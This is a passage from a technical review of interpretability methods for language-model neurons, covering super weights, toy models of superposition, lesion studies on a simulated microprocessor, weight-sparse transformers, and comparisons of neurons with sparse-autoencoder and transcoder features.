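The study also weakens the claim that some models have no super weights. Subramanian and colleagues saw no effect in five models, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qin and colleagues made instruction-tuned versions of these three collapse by removing 4, 4 and 11 units, respectively. Models may depend on a few larger components in a similar way. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that models built from many small MLP blocks, or experts, rely heavily on a very small number of them.

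A model can lose an ability when the weights of such a unit are changed, even if the unit doesn't hold that ability. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B normally gives "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most probable next word is "the", at 9%. This prompt alone might suggest that neuron 7003 stores the opposite of "hot". But the model now favours common words such as "the" everywhere, so the same removal would support a similar claim about almost any other word.

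The benchmark results have the same problem. After Qin and colleagues removed the critical units, three large models scored exactly zero on all seven tests. One of these was MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10%. The test accepted answers only in a fixed format, so a score of zero means the models had stopped using that format. It doesn't show whether they still represented the facts that the questions were about.

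An intervention is evidence about a concept only if it affects that concept much more than other things. By this standard, Dai and colleagues' modest edit to 20 columns is better evidence of what neurons do than any of these collapses, because it doubled the perplexity for places of birth and left it almost unchanged for other relations.

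## Theory, and tests on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up what a neuron in a trained language model does, so when two methods disagree, it is often hard to tell which one is wrong. Researchers can get around this by testing the methods on systems they already understand completely. The simplest of these systems has two neurons and can be analysed with arithmetic alone.

### Two features in two neurons

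Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features, A and B, along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If only A is present, with a value of 1, both neurons have an activation of 0.71. If only B is present, with the same value, neuron 1 has an activation of 0.71 and neuron 2 has −0.71. Each neuron responds to both features, but later layers can still recover each feature's value exactly by summing the activations, weighted by that feature's direction.

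This is what two interventions do to an input that contains only A:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out of A | Read-out of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 at zero | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B's direction removed | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero halves the read-out of A and creates a false reading of B, which isn't in the input. Removing B's direction subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. That part is zero here, so A is unaffected.

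The effect of removing a neuron also depends on what else is in the input. If A and B are both present, neuron 1 has an activation of 1.41 and neuron 2 has an activation of 0. Setting neuron 1 to zero erases both features, while setting neuron 2 to zero does nothing. Someone who tested only inputs like this would conclude that neuron 2 is useless. Setting each neuron to its mean activation instead of zero wouldn't help much if the features are rare, because both means would be close to zero.

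This layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and rotating the two directions by 45 degrees would achieve this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses the same rotation to show that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Superposition requires the features' directions to overlap, but these two are perpendicular.

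### Three features in two neurons

With three features in two neurons, some overlap is unavoidable. Let A, B and C point 120 degrees apart, so each has a cosine of −0.5 with the other two. If only A is present, the read-outs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

Removing B's direction now lowers the read-out of A from 1 to 0.75, even though B wasn't in the input, because part of A lies along B's direction and is removed too. If A points along neuron 1, removing A's direction is the same operation as setting neuron 1 to zero, and it lowers the read-out of B from 1 to 0.75. So directions did better in the first example because they were perpendicular. Directions that aren't perpendicular can interfere with each other, just as neurons do.

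A more careful intervention subtracts only as much of B as the ReLU read-out shows. If only A is present, the read-out for B is zero, so A keeps its value of 1. If A and B are both present, each reads as only 0.5, so the intervention removes half of B, and A then reads as 0.75. If all three features are equally present, their contributions cancel and both neurons are at zero, as they are when the input contains none of the features, so no method could recover the features from that layer.

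### When networks share neurons

Why would training produce an arrangement with such flaws? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

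h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

How the network stored five features in two dimensions depended on how rare the features were. When they were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

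A smaller case from Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. A network has one dimension for two features, each present (with a value of 1) with probability p. If the network stores one and drops the other, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, a ReLU read-out is wrong only when both are present and cancel out, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 for sharing and 0.1 for dropping a feature. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and its relative advantage grows as the features become rarer. Most concepts in language are very rare, so a language model has a lot to gain from sharing.

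In the same case, a linear probe without a ReLU can explain at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A low score from such a probe therefore doesn't show that the feature is missing.

The hidden layer in this first model has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes its coordinates neurons in the sense used here. They gave the network ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. For each level of rarity, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the best one:

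| How often each feature is present | What the five neurons hold |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each |
| 20% to 50% | Three hold one feature each, and two share three features |
| 15% | Two hold one feature each, and three share five features |
| 12% | One holds one feature, and four share six features |
| 5% to 8% | All five share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature is a pair of neurons |

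The most important features kept their own neurons longest. In the last row, no feature has a neuron to itself, but the code is still simple because each feature uses a different pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Removing one neuron from that network would damage four features without completely erasing any of them.

A third set of networks had to compute the absolute value of each feature. This normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features. When the networks were given 100 features, each neuron handled only one if the features were common. When each feature was present 1% of the time, some neurons handled one feature and others handled several. At 0.1%, every neuron handled many features.

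Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations have mixed causes. Many neurons in language models show the same pattern.

Some neurons existed only to correct others. Suppose a neuron's input weights are 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and its output weights are ½ for A and 2 for B. If only A is present, with a value of 1, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the output for A, as it should, but also adds 4 to the output for B. A second neuron in the network strongly inhibited B in this case. Removing that neuron would leave the false 4 in the output for B, so a researcher could easily conclude from an ablation study that the second neuron is essential for B on inputs that don't contain B.

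These networks behave like real ones in several ways, but Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear which results generalise. The researchers chose the features and how rare and important each one was, whereas nobody has an independent list of a language model's features to compare results with.

### Later theory

Superposition is also just one cause of shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. Random initialization can link two features to the same neuron by chance, and some kinds of training then preserve that link.

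Results from 2025 and 2026 give a better idea of how many features a layer can hold. Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how wide a layer must be for a single linear read-out to work for every combination of up to k features active at once. The required width grows roughly with k², but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Doubling the number of features active at once therefore roughly quadruples the required width, while doubling the total number of features increases it only slightly. More elaborate decoders need a width that grows roughly with k.

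The amount of superposition in a network also depends on its training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found in toy models that changing the weight decay (a setting that shrinks weights during training) changes the amount of superposition. It also found that features in these models tend to be either almost fully represented or absent, and that frequent features are represented better. The paper predicts that a model's loss should fall in inverse proportion to its width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But that comparison treats each token as a feature and looks only at the model's final matrix, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

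Storing features is easier than computing with them, and early evidence that a network could compute more functions than it had neurons has not held up. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. They took this as a sign that it was computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an accidental mixing of the features in the task, and found that it disappeared without the mixing.

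Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network shared its neurons among features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The researchers copied one feature's pattern of activation onto another feature's neurons, and in every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. Intervening on the right set of neurons therefore worked even though no single neuron had a meaningful label, but the researchers needed to know how the network encoded the features to choose that set.

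Theory also gives a reason to distrust some positive results from probes. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed that a linear read-out from a suitable layer with random weights can detect whether both inputs in any given pair are present. A probe that detects "A and B" in a trained model may therefore have found something that training didn't put there.

### A microprocessor with a Donkey Kong transistor

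Neuroscientists have long used recordings and lesions to find out what parts of the brain do. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried these methods on a chip that engineers understand at every level, the MOS 6502 used in early Apple and Atari machines. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

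In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, and in some cases only one. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong would be specific to that game, but transistors carry out basic operations that many programs use.

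But the chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits. Any program can use these circuits, and none is dedicated to Donkey Kong. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that uses a certain operation while starting, then a transistor needed for that operation will look specific to Donkey Kong. A fourth game that used the same operation would also fail without that transistor. "Needed for Donkey Kong but not for the other two" is true, but it reflects the choice of games more than the transistor's function.

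Recording the transistors' activity was no more reliable. The switching rates of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although the chip's design shows that these transistors have no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect that the switching rates and the brightness both varied with the stage of the game. They also looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, and some of these followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those are real variables in the processor, but knowing about them explains little of how it works.

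The experiment doesn't show that lesions are always uninformative, since a chip differs from a neural network in many ways and whether a game starts is a very crude measure. Jonas and Kording think their lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation. Some of the better studies of language models, such as Lakretz and colleagues' work on number agreement, have the model do something like this. But a neuron that matters for one benchmark and not for two others is much like the Donkey Kong transistor.

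### Transformers with a known circuit

Researchers can also build transformers whose workings they know. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, so its users know in advance which part holds which variable. These weights look little like those of trained models. InterpBench, a collection from 2024, comes closer to ordinary models by training transformers to follow a known circuit. During training, researchers copy the activations of chosen parts from one input to another, and the output has to change as it would in the known circuit, while the other parts must have no effect. With either tool, researchers can count the parts that a method wrongly includes or misses. But the circuits in InterpBench mostly consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so a method could find them all without identifying what any single neuron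 does.

OpenAI researchers instead let training form the circuit, but constrained the model to make the circuit easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied hallucination neurons, trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, and spreading a concept over many neurons would have used up scarce nonzero weights.

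They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked:

1. *Give every node a switch.* A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream.
2. *Replace whatever is off.* A node that is off has its mean activation over the training data at every token.
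3. *Train the switches.* Training favours a low loss on the task and a small number of nodes, until the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 remains. That corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The search selected circuits that were sufficient for the task, so their sufficiency is expected. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, which is more independent of the search. When they replaced only a circuit's nodes with their means and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task fell severely.

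The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, so it can be described completely. One neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on both kinds of opening quotation mark. A second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. The recordings, weights and interventions all agree for these two neurons, but only some of the circuit's nodes kept a single meaning across all the training data.

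Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists. In a simplified example, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40 tokens, which is lower than the 0.1 that one bracket gives over 10 tokens. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained extra opening brackets. Predicting new errors is much harder than passing an ablation test on the inputs used to find the circuit, so this is the best evidence that the explanation is right.

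The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Explaining each one took about a day. The account of the bracket circuit leaves out 48 neurons in a later MLP layer and 11 attention channels. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### What carries over to ordinary models

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of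 millions of nonzero weights.

Width seems to help in other networks too. Shi and colleagues report that Kong and colleagues (2026) split neurons into several sparser ones without adding nonzero weights, and the networks became less polysemantic and more accurate on logic tasks. Mixture-of-experts models might get a similar benefit with less computation, because most of their neurons are idle on any one token. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, but the survey found no direct test of this.

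Gao and colleagues trained a sparse transformer alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They changed one residual-stream coordinate in the sparse model that encoded the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model. The change to the dense model was also made along a direction in its residual stream, so it doesn't identify any neuron there.

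*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compared single weights in sparse and dense models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models, which included the ordinary language model Pythia-70m. Interpretable single units therefore seem to be a product of sparse training, and finding them in sparse models gives little reason to expect them in others. Dense models may still use the same algorithms as sparse ones. Those of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, as they would if they too averaged over brackets, but the failure could have another cause.

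## Neurons and distributed directions compared on the same tasks

In a dense model, a researcher who finds no single neuron for a concept can look for a direction instead. Some methods find directions from labelled examples of the concept. Others use no labels and produce a long list of directions for the researcher to search. Several groups have compared directions with neurons on the same models and tasks, but their results often disagree, partly because they use "neuron" to mean different things.

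### Directions from labelled examples

The simplest labelled direction is a *difference of means*. Average the activations h over examples that contain concept X, average them over examples that don't, and subtract:

v = mean(h with X) − mean(h without X)

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by taking a difference of mean activations. The weights of a linear probe give another candidate direction, which can be very different. Suppose coordinate 1 holds the concept plus some unrelated quantity n, while coordinate 2 holds n alone. The means differ only in coordinate 1, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 to cancel n, so its direction is (1, −1). The probe detects the concept better, but moving the activations along its direction also changes coordinate 2, which has nothing to do with the concept.

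*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) chooses a direction by its effect on the output. To find what carries the country of a city, a researcher would:

1. *Record two vectors.* Run the model on a prompt about Paris and one about Tokyo, and store the hidden vector at the same place in each.
2. *Start with random directions.* Take k perpendicular directions of length 1 as the rows of a matrix R.
3. *Swap along them.* Run the Paris prompt again with the hidden vector

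   h_new = h_Paris + Rᵀ(R·h_Tokyo − R·h_Paris)

This has Tokyo's values along the k directions and Paris's values everywhere else. If the model doesn't now name Japan as the country, gradient descent changes R but not the model's own weights. The procedure is repeated over many pairs of cities, and the finished R is then tested on new pairs.

Patching a single neuron is the special case in which R has one row, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. DAS can do better because it has far more freedom in choosing R, but that freedom also makes its success weaker evidence that the model itself uses the direction.

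### Directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its list of directions from unlabelled activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. For a vector of activations x, each feature i has an activation

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

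and the SAE rebuilds x from the active features:

x̂ = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here e_i is the feature's encoder vector, d_i is its decoder vector (the direction it stands for), and b_i and b are constants. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which keeps most features at zero on any one token. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink it by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector long.

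In the toy example of three overlapping features in two neurons, an SAE with one encoder and one decoder vector along each of the three directions, and no constants, rebuilds x exactly if only A is present. If A and B are both present, it rebuilds only half of x, because each has an activation of 0.5. The penalty also makes activations too small. For a feature with a true value of 1, (1 − f)² + λf is smallest when f = 1 − λ/2. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping only the k largest activations (*TopK*) or by setting activations below a learned threshold to zero (*JumpReLU*).

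The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. All three SAEs in the study explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the features in the largest one were *dead*, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion live features.

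A *transcoder* has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. An SAE feature describes the model's state at one point, while a transcoder feature has an input side and an output side, like a neuron. Researchers can therefore use a transcoder in place of the MLP block and trace a computation through it.

### Isolating one variable

*RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for example the country of Paris but not its language. It compares five families of methods on Llama 2 7B, including distributed alignment search (DAS) and differential binary masking. Both learn from labels, but differential binary masking can only choose which coordinates to swap, so it is the neuron-like counterpart of DAS. Both improved when training also penalised changes to the other attributes, and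 DAS trained this way gave the best results.

A year later, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) reported a similar result in *MIB*, a larger benchmark that covers four tasks and five models. DAS was again the best way to find a given variable, and SAE features were no better than "neurons", meaning the plain coordinates of a hidden vector. If that vector is the residual stream, its coordinates are close to arbitrary, so the result is mainly evidence against SAEs and provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

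The result doesn't show that SAEs find the wrong directions either, because DAS trains on the variable it will be tested on, while an SAE must already have learned a suitable feature. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on the same benchmark, where entries that used nonlinear functions to extract the variable improved substantially on earlier ones. Models may not store some variables along straight directions, or the nonlinear methods may do better just because they are flexible enough to fit more things. These scores therefore need to be checked on prompts quite unlike the training ones.

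Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to a RAVEL result for MLP neurons themselves in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They tested neurons, SAEs and transcoders with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs that includes a version of RAVEL. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, interventions on neurons left the other attributes unchanged 95% of the time, compared with 98.5% for SAE features. But interventions on neurons changed the intended attribute only 1.2% of the time, and those on SAE features only 0.2%. An intervention that does nothing would score 100% on the first measure, so neither method isolated anything here.

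### When a direction works by an unused path

Makelov and colleagues described a more specific weakness of DAS in 2023. Swapping activations along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

Swapping activations along a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction, as an example with two neurons shows. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. Neuron 2 would push the model towards a plural verb if it were active, but it is always at 0. The model gets the number of the verb from elsewhere. Now take a singular sentence, with activations (−1, 0), and swap in the value from a plural sentence, (1, 0), along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two sentences differ by (2, 0), and the part of that difference along the diagonal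 is (1, 1). Adding this to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), so neuron 2 is now active and pushes the model towards a plural verb.

Neither neuron has any role in the normal run, even though the experiment looks like a success. Neuron 1 differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 would affect the output if it changed, but it normally stays constant. Swapping both neurons completely gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output. It is therefore a warning sign when a swap along one direction works better than swapping the whole layer.

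This risk is especially large for directions fitted to MLP activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the down projection turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 independent directions in the space of neuron activations have no effect on the output. DAS can borrow from any of them. Patching one neuron can't produce this illusion, because the neuron moves only between values that it takes in normal runs and writes what it normally writes. (Another neuron may still cancel it out.)

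Makelov and colleagues found examples in real models, including one in the Mary-and-John task. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, argued that many explanations most people would accept also count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples came from how the directions had been trained and evaluated. The first objection seems right, since a direction that the model really uses will often include some part that doesn't affect later layers. But the arithmetic of the two-neuron case isn't in dispute. Researchers can test for this kind of illusion by splitting a direction into the part that doesn't affect later layers and the part that does, then checking whether the second part varies with the concept in normal text.

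### Facts

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, found evidence in favour of directions when they compared SAE features with knowledge neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They removed the units most strongly linked to a fact and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer, as a share of its original value. Removing features of the residual stream after the MLP block lowered the probability by about 85%, and removing knowledge neurons lowered it by about half as much. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times as much as removing the top neuron.

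However, these units come from different parts of the model. The residual stream holds the output of every earlier layer, so one feature there can combine the output of many neurons in many layers. It is fairer to compare neurons with SAE features of the MLP activations. Those features also did much better than neurons, and only slightly worse than the residual-stream features.

The method of removal also complicates the comparison. To remove a feature, Chen and colleagues encoded the activations, set the feature to zero, and replaced the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This also removed everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which doesn't happen when a neuron is set to zero. Unless the baseline is a model with reconstructed activations, some of the damage attributed to removing features comes from reconstruction error.

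They then looked at neurons and features linked to five kinds of fact and varied the share of the input that concerned those facts from 0% to 100%. The features' activations rose steadily with the share. The neurons were clearly active even at 0%, and their average activation barely changed between 60% and 100%. This is good evidence that the neurons also respond to other things, but the contrast is probably exaggerated because a JumpReLU feature is exactly zero below its threshold, whereas the neurons had no threshold to remove their weak activations.

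### Description scores

Published scores also mostly favour features. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random features and 100 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet, then predict their activations from the descriptions. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. They also checked whether the features were simply copies of neurons. For 82% of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, where GPT-4o mini made the predictions, features scored about 0.6 and neurons about a quarter of that.

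Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gap, and they also tested a version of the neurons in which only the ten most active on each token count. In their description test, a language model has to predict whether a unit is active on new text. In their probing test, a small classifier has to detect properties such as sentiment. These are the scores for one middle layer of each model:

| | Description, Gemma 2 2B | Description, Llama 3.1 8B | Probing, Gemma 2 2B | Probing, Llama 3.1 8B |
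|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 | 0.827 | 0.876 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.768 | 0.832 |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.846 | 0.879 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | – | 0.854 | – |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.679 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.837 |

The untrained model in the last row is the baseline for the others, and its neurons already score 0.66 to 0.68 on descriptions. Above that baseline, the ten most active neurons get at least 90% of the SAE's advantage in both models, and the full set of neurons gets much less. So a good part of the usual gap between neurons and features seems to come from the many weak activations that neurons have and features don't. The probing scores are less convincing, because the ten most active neurons do slightly worse on them than an untrained model.

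SAEs had a clearer lead in a test of removing one of two correlated properties from a classifier, such as gender from one that predicts professions. They scored 0.17 and 0.22 in the two models, against 0.05 or less for neurons, though Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are very unstable. Neurons did better on *absorption*, which measures whether a simple concept, such as "starts with S", splits over several units. They scored zero, which is ideal, and the SAEs scored 0.09 and 0.10.

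One researcher then looked at 50 random units of each kind in Gemma 2 2B without knowing where they came from. The researcher found clear patterns in 14 neurons, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. The number for neurons was 18 when only the ten most active at a time were considered. The transcoder's lead came mostly from shallow patterns such as a single word. Small differences between these counts mean little because all the judgments came from one person, who was also involved in the research.

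The results of most of these comparisons depend on which activations the judge sees. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this in Gemma 3 4B. They showed a model ten excerpts that activated unit A and ten that activated unit B, then asked it which unit a new excerpt activated. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be as good as a feature's label, but it covers less of what the neuron does.

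### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

Researchers have compared neurons and features most thoroughly on the question of how many units it takes to make a verb agree with its subject. A set of units that does so is a *circuit*. Let m be the average logit difference in favour of the right verb form. Write m(M) for the full model, m(C) for a run in which every unit outside circuit C has its mean activation, m(M∖C) for a run in which the circuit's own units have their means instead, and m(∅) for a run in which all units do. Then

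Faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and it falls to 0 when all units are set to their means. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit still gives 1, the completeness is 0.25, which means the circuit leaves out units that can produce part of the logit difference.

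Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, found that explaining a model's behaviour took far fewer SAE features than neurons. In Pythia-70M, about 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. In Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. But the feature circuits could also include *error nodes*, which hold whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Each error node is a whole vector, so counting it as one unit understates the size of the feature circuits. When the researchers removed the error nodes of the residual stream, the feature circuits did far worse. They also called any coordinate of the model's hidden vectors a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinearity came just before it.

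Arora and colleagues argue that this choice of neurons explains much of the gap. They repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. In this experiment, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP output.

This is probably because the down projection spreads each neuron's contribution over the whole output. If a single neuron carries the subject's number, a circuit of neurons must include only that one. Its column in the down projection has nonzero values in nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit of coordinates must include a large share of them to carry the same information. The attribution scores are consistent with this explanation. Neuron scores varied more than MLP output scores and included more very large values, so the top few accounted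 for more of the total. The top neuron scores also came from layers throughout the model, whereas the top MLP output scores were concentrated in the last two layers.

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues eliminated the remaining difference with another attribution method, *RelP*. Like the simplest gradient estimate of patching, RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats RMSNorm's divisor, the attention weights, and the sigmoid in SiLU (the gate value times its sigmoid) as constants.

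A gated neuron still multiplies its gate value g by its up value u, so multiplying each value by its gradient counts the activation twice. With g = 3 and u = 2, the sigmoid is 0.95 and the activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2 = 5.7, but the gate and the up part each get a credit of 5.7. RelP halves the gradient at this step so that the credit doesn't double every time a path goes through an MLP block. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs ten in this study. The final test uses the original model, not the simplified copy.

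With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts twice, so the number of different neurons may be lower. A six-token prompt has about 2.8 million such neuron-position pairs. The neurons matched the SAE circuits without error nodes, which the SAE circuits could again use. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B were similar.

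This is the best evidence so far that neurons can be as good a basis as SAE features, but it covers only one fairly simple behaviour and four sentence patterns. The attention heads keep running in these tests, so the 200 neurons explain the MLP blocks' part in subject-verb agreement but not how information about the subject's grammatical number reaches the verb.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a question earlier researchers had studied in a different model using transcoders that write to several layers. From 257 high-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups. For example, scaling down the "Texas" group made the model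 name the capital of another state. They chose the neurons by hand and set the scaling factor separately for each group, which made success easier. A stronger result is that changing a single neuron, neuron 8079 in layer 23, switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons and learned features give similar circuits, they may often be the same thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for *neuron features*, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder vectors both match those of a single neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match is much closer than chance would produce, since the best of 20,000 random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream would have a similarity of only about 0.08 to a given vector.

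In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, 8.9% of the features two-thirds of the way through the model were neuron features, but they made up 63.8% of all feature activations there because they were active much more often than the rest. Across the published transcoders, neuron features' share of activations at this depth ranged from 38% to 83% and was over half in most of them. Ye and colleagues compared decoder vectors with neurons' output vectors in Gemma 2 2B and found that 66% of transcoder features had no neuron with a similarity above 0.3. This is consistent with the activation shares because they counted features in the dictionary, most of which are rarely active, rather than activations.

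A neuron feature is usually a more selective version of its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the layer's 32 most active. The transcoder therefore adds, among other things, a cutoff between active and inactive.

Several features from earlier case studies turned out to be neuron features. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that track position in a line of text followed a single neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, three transcoders had neuron features for the 28 addition neurons, and removing their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

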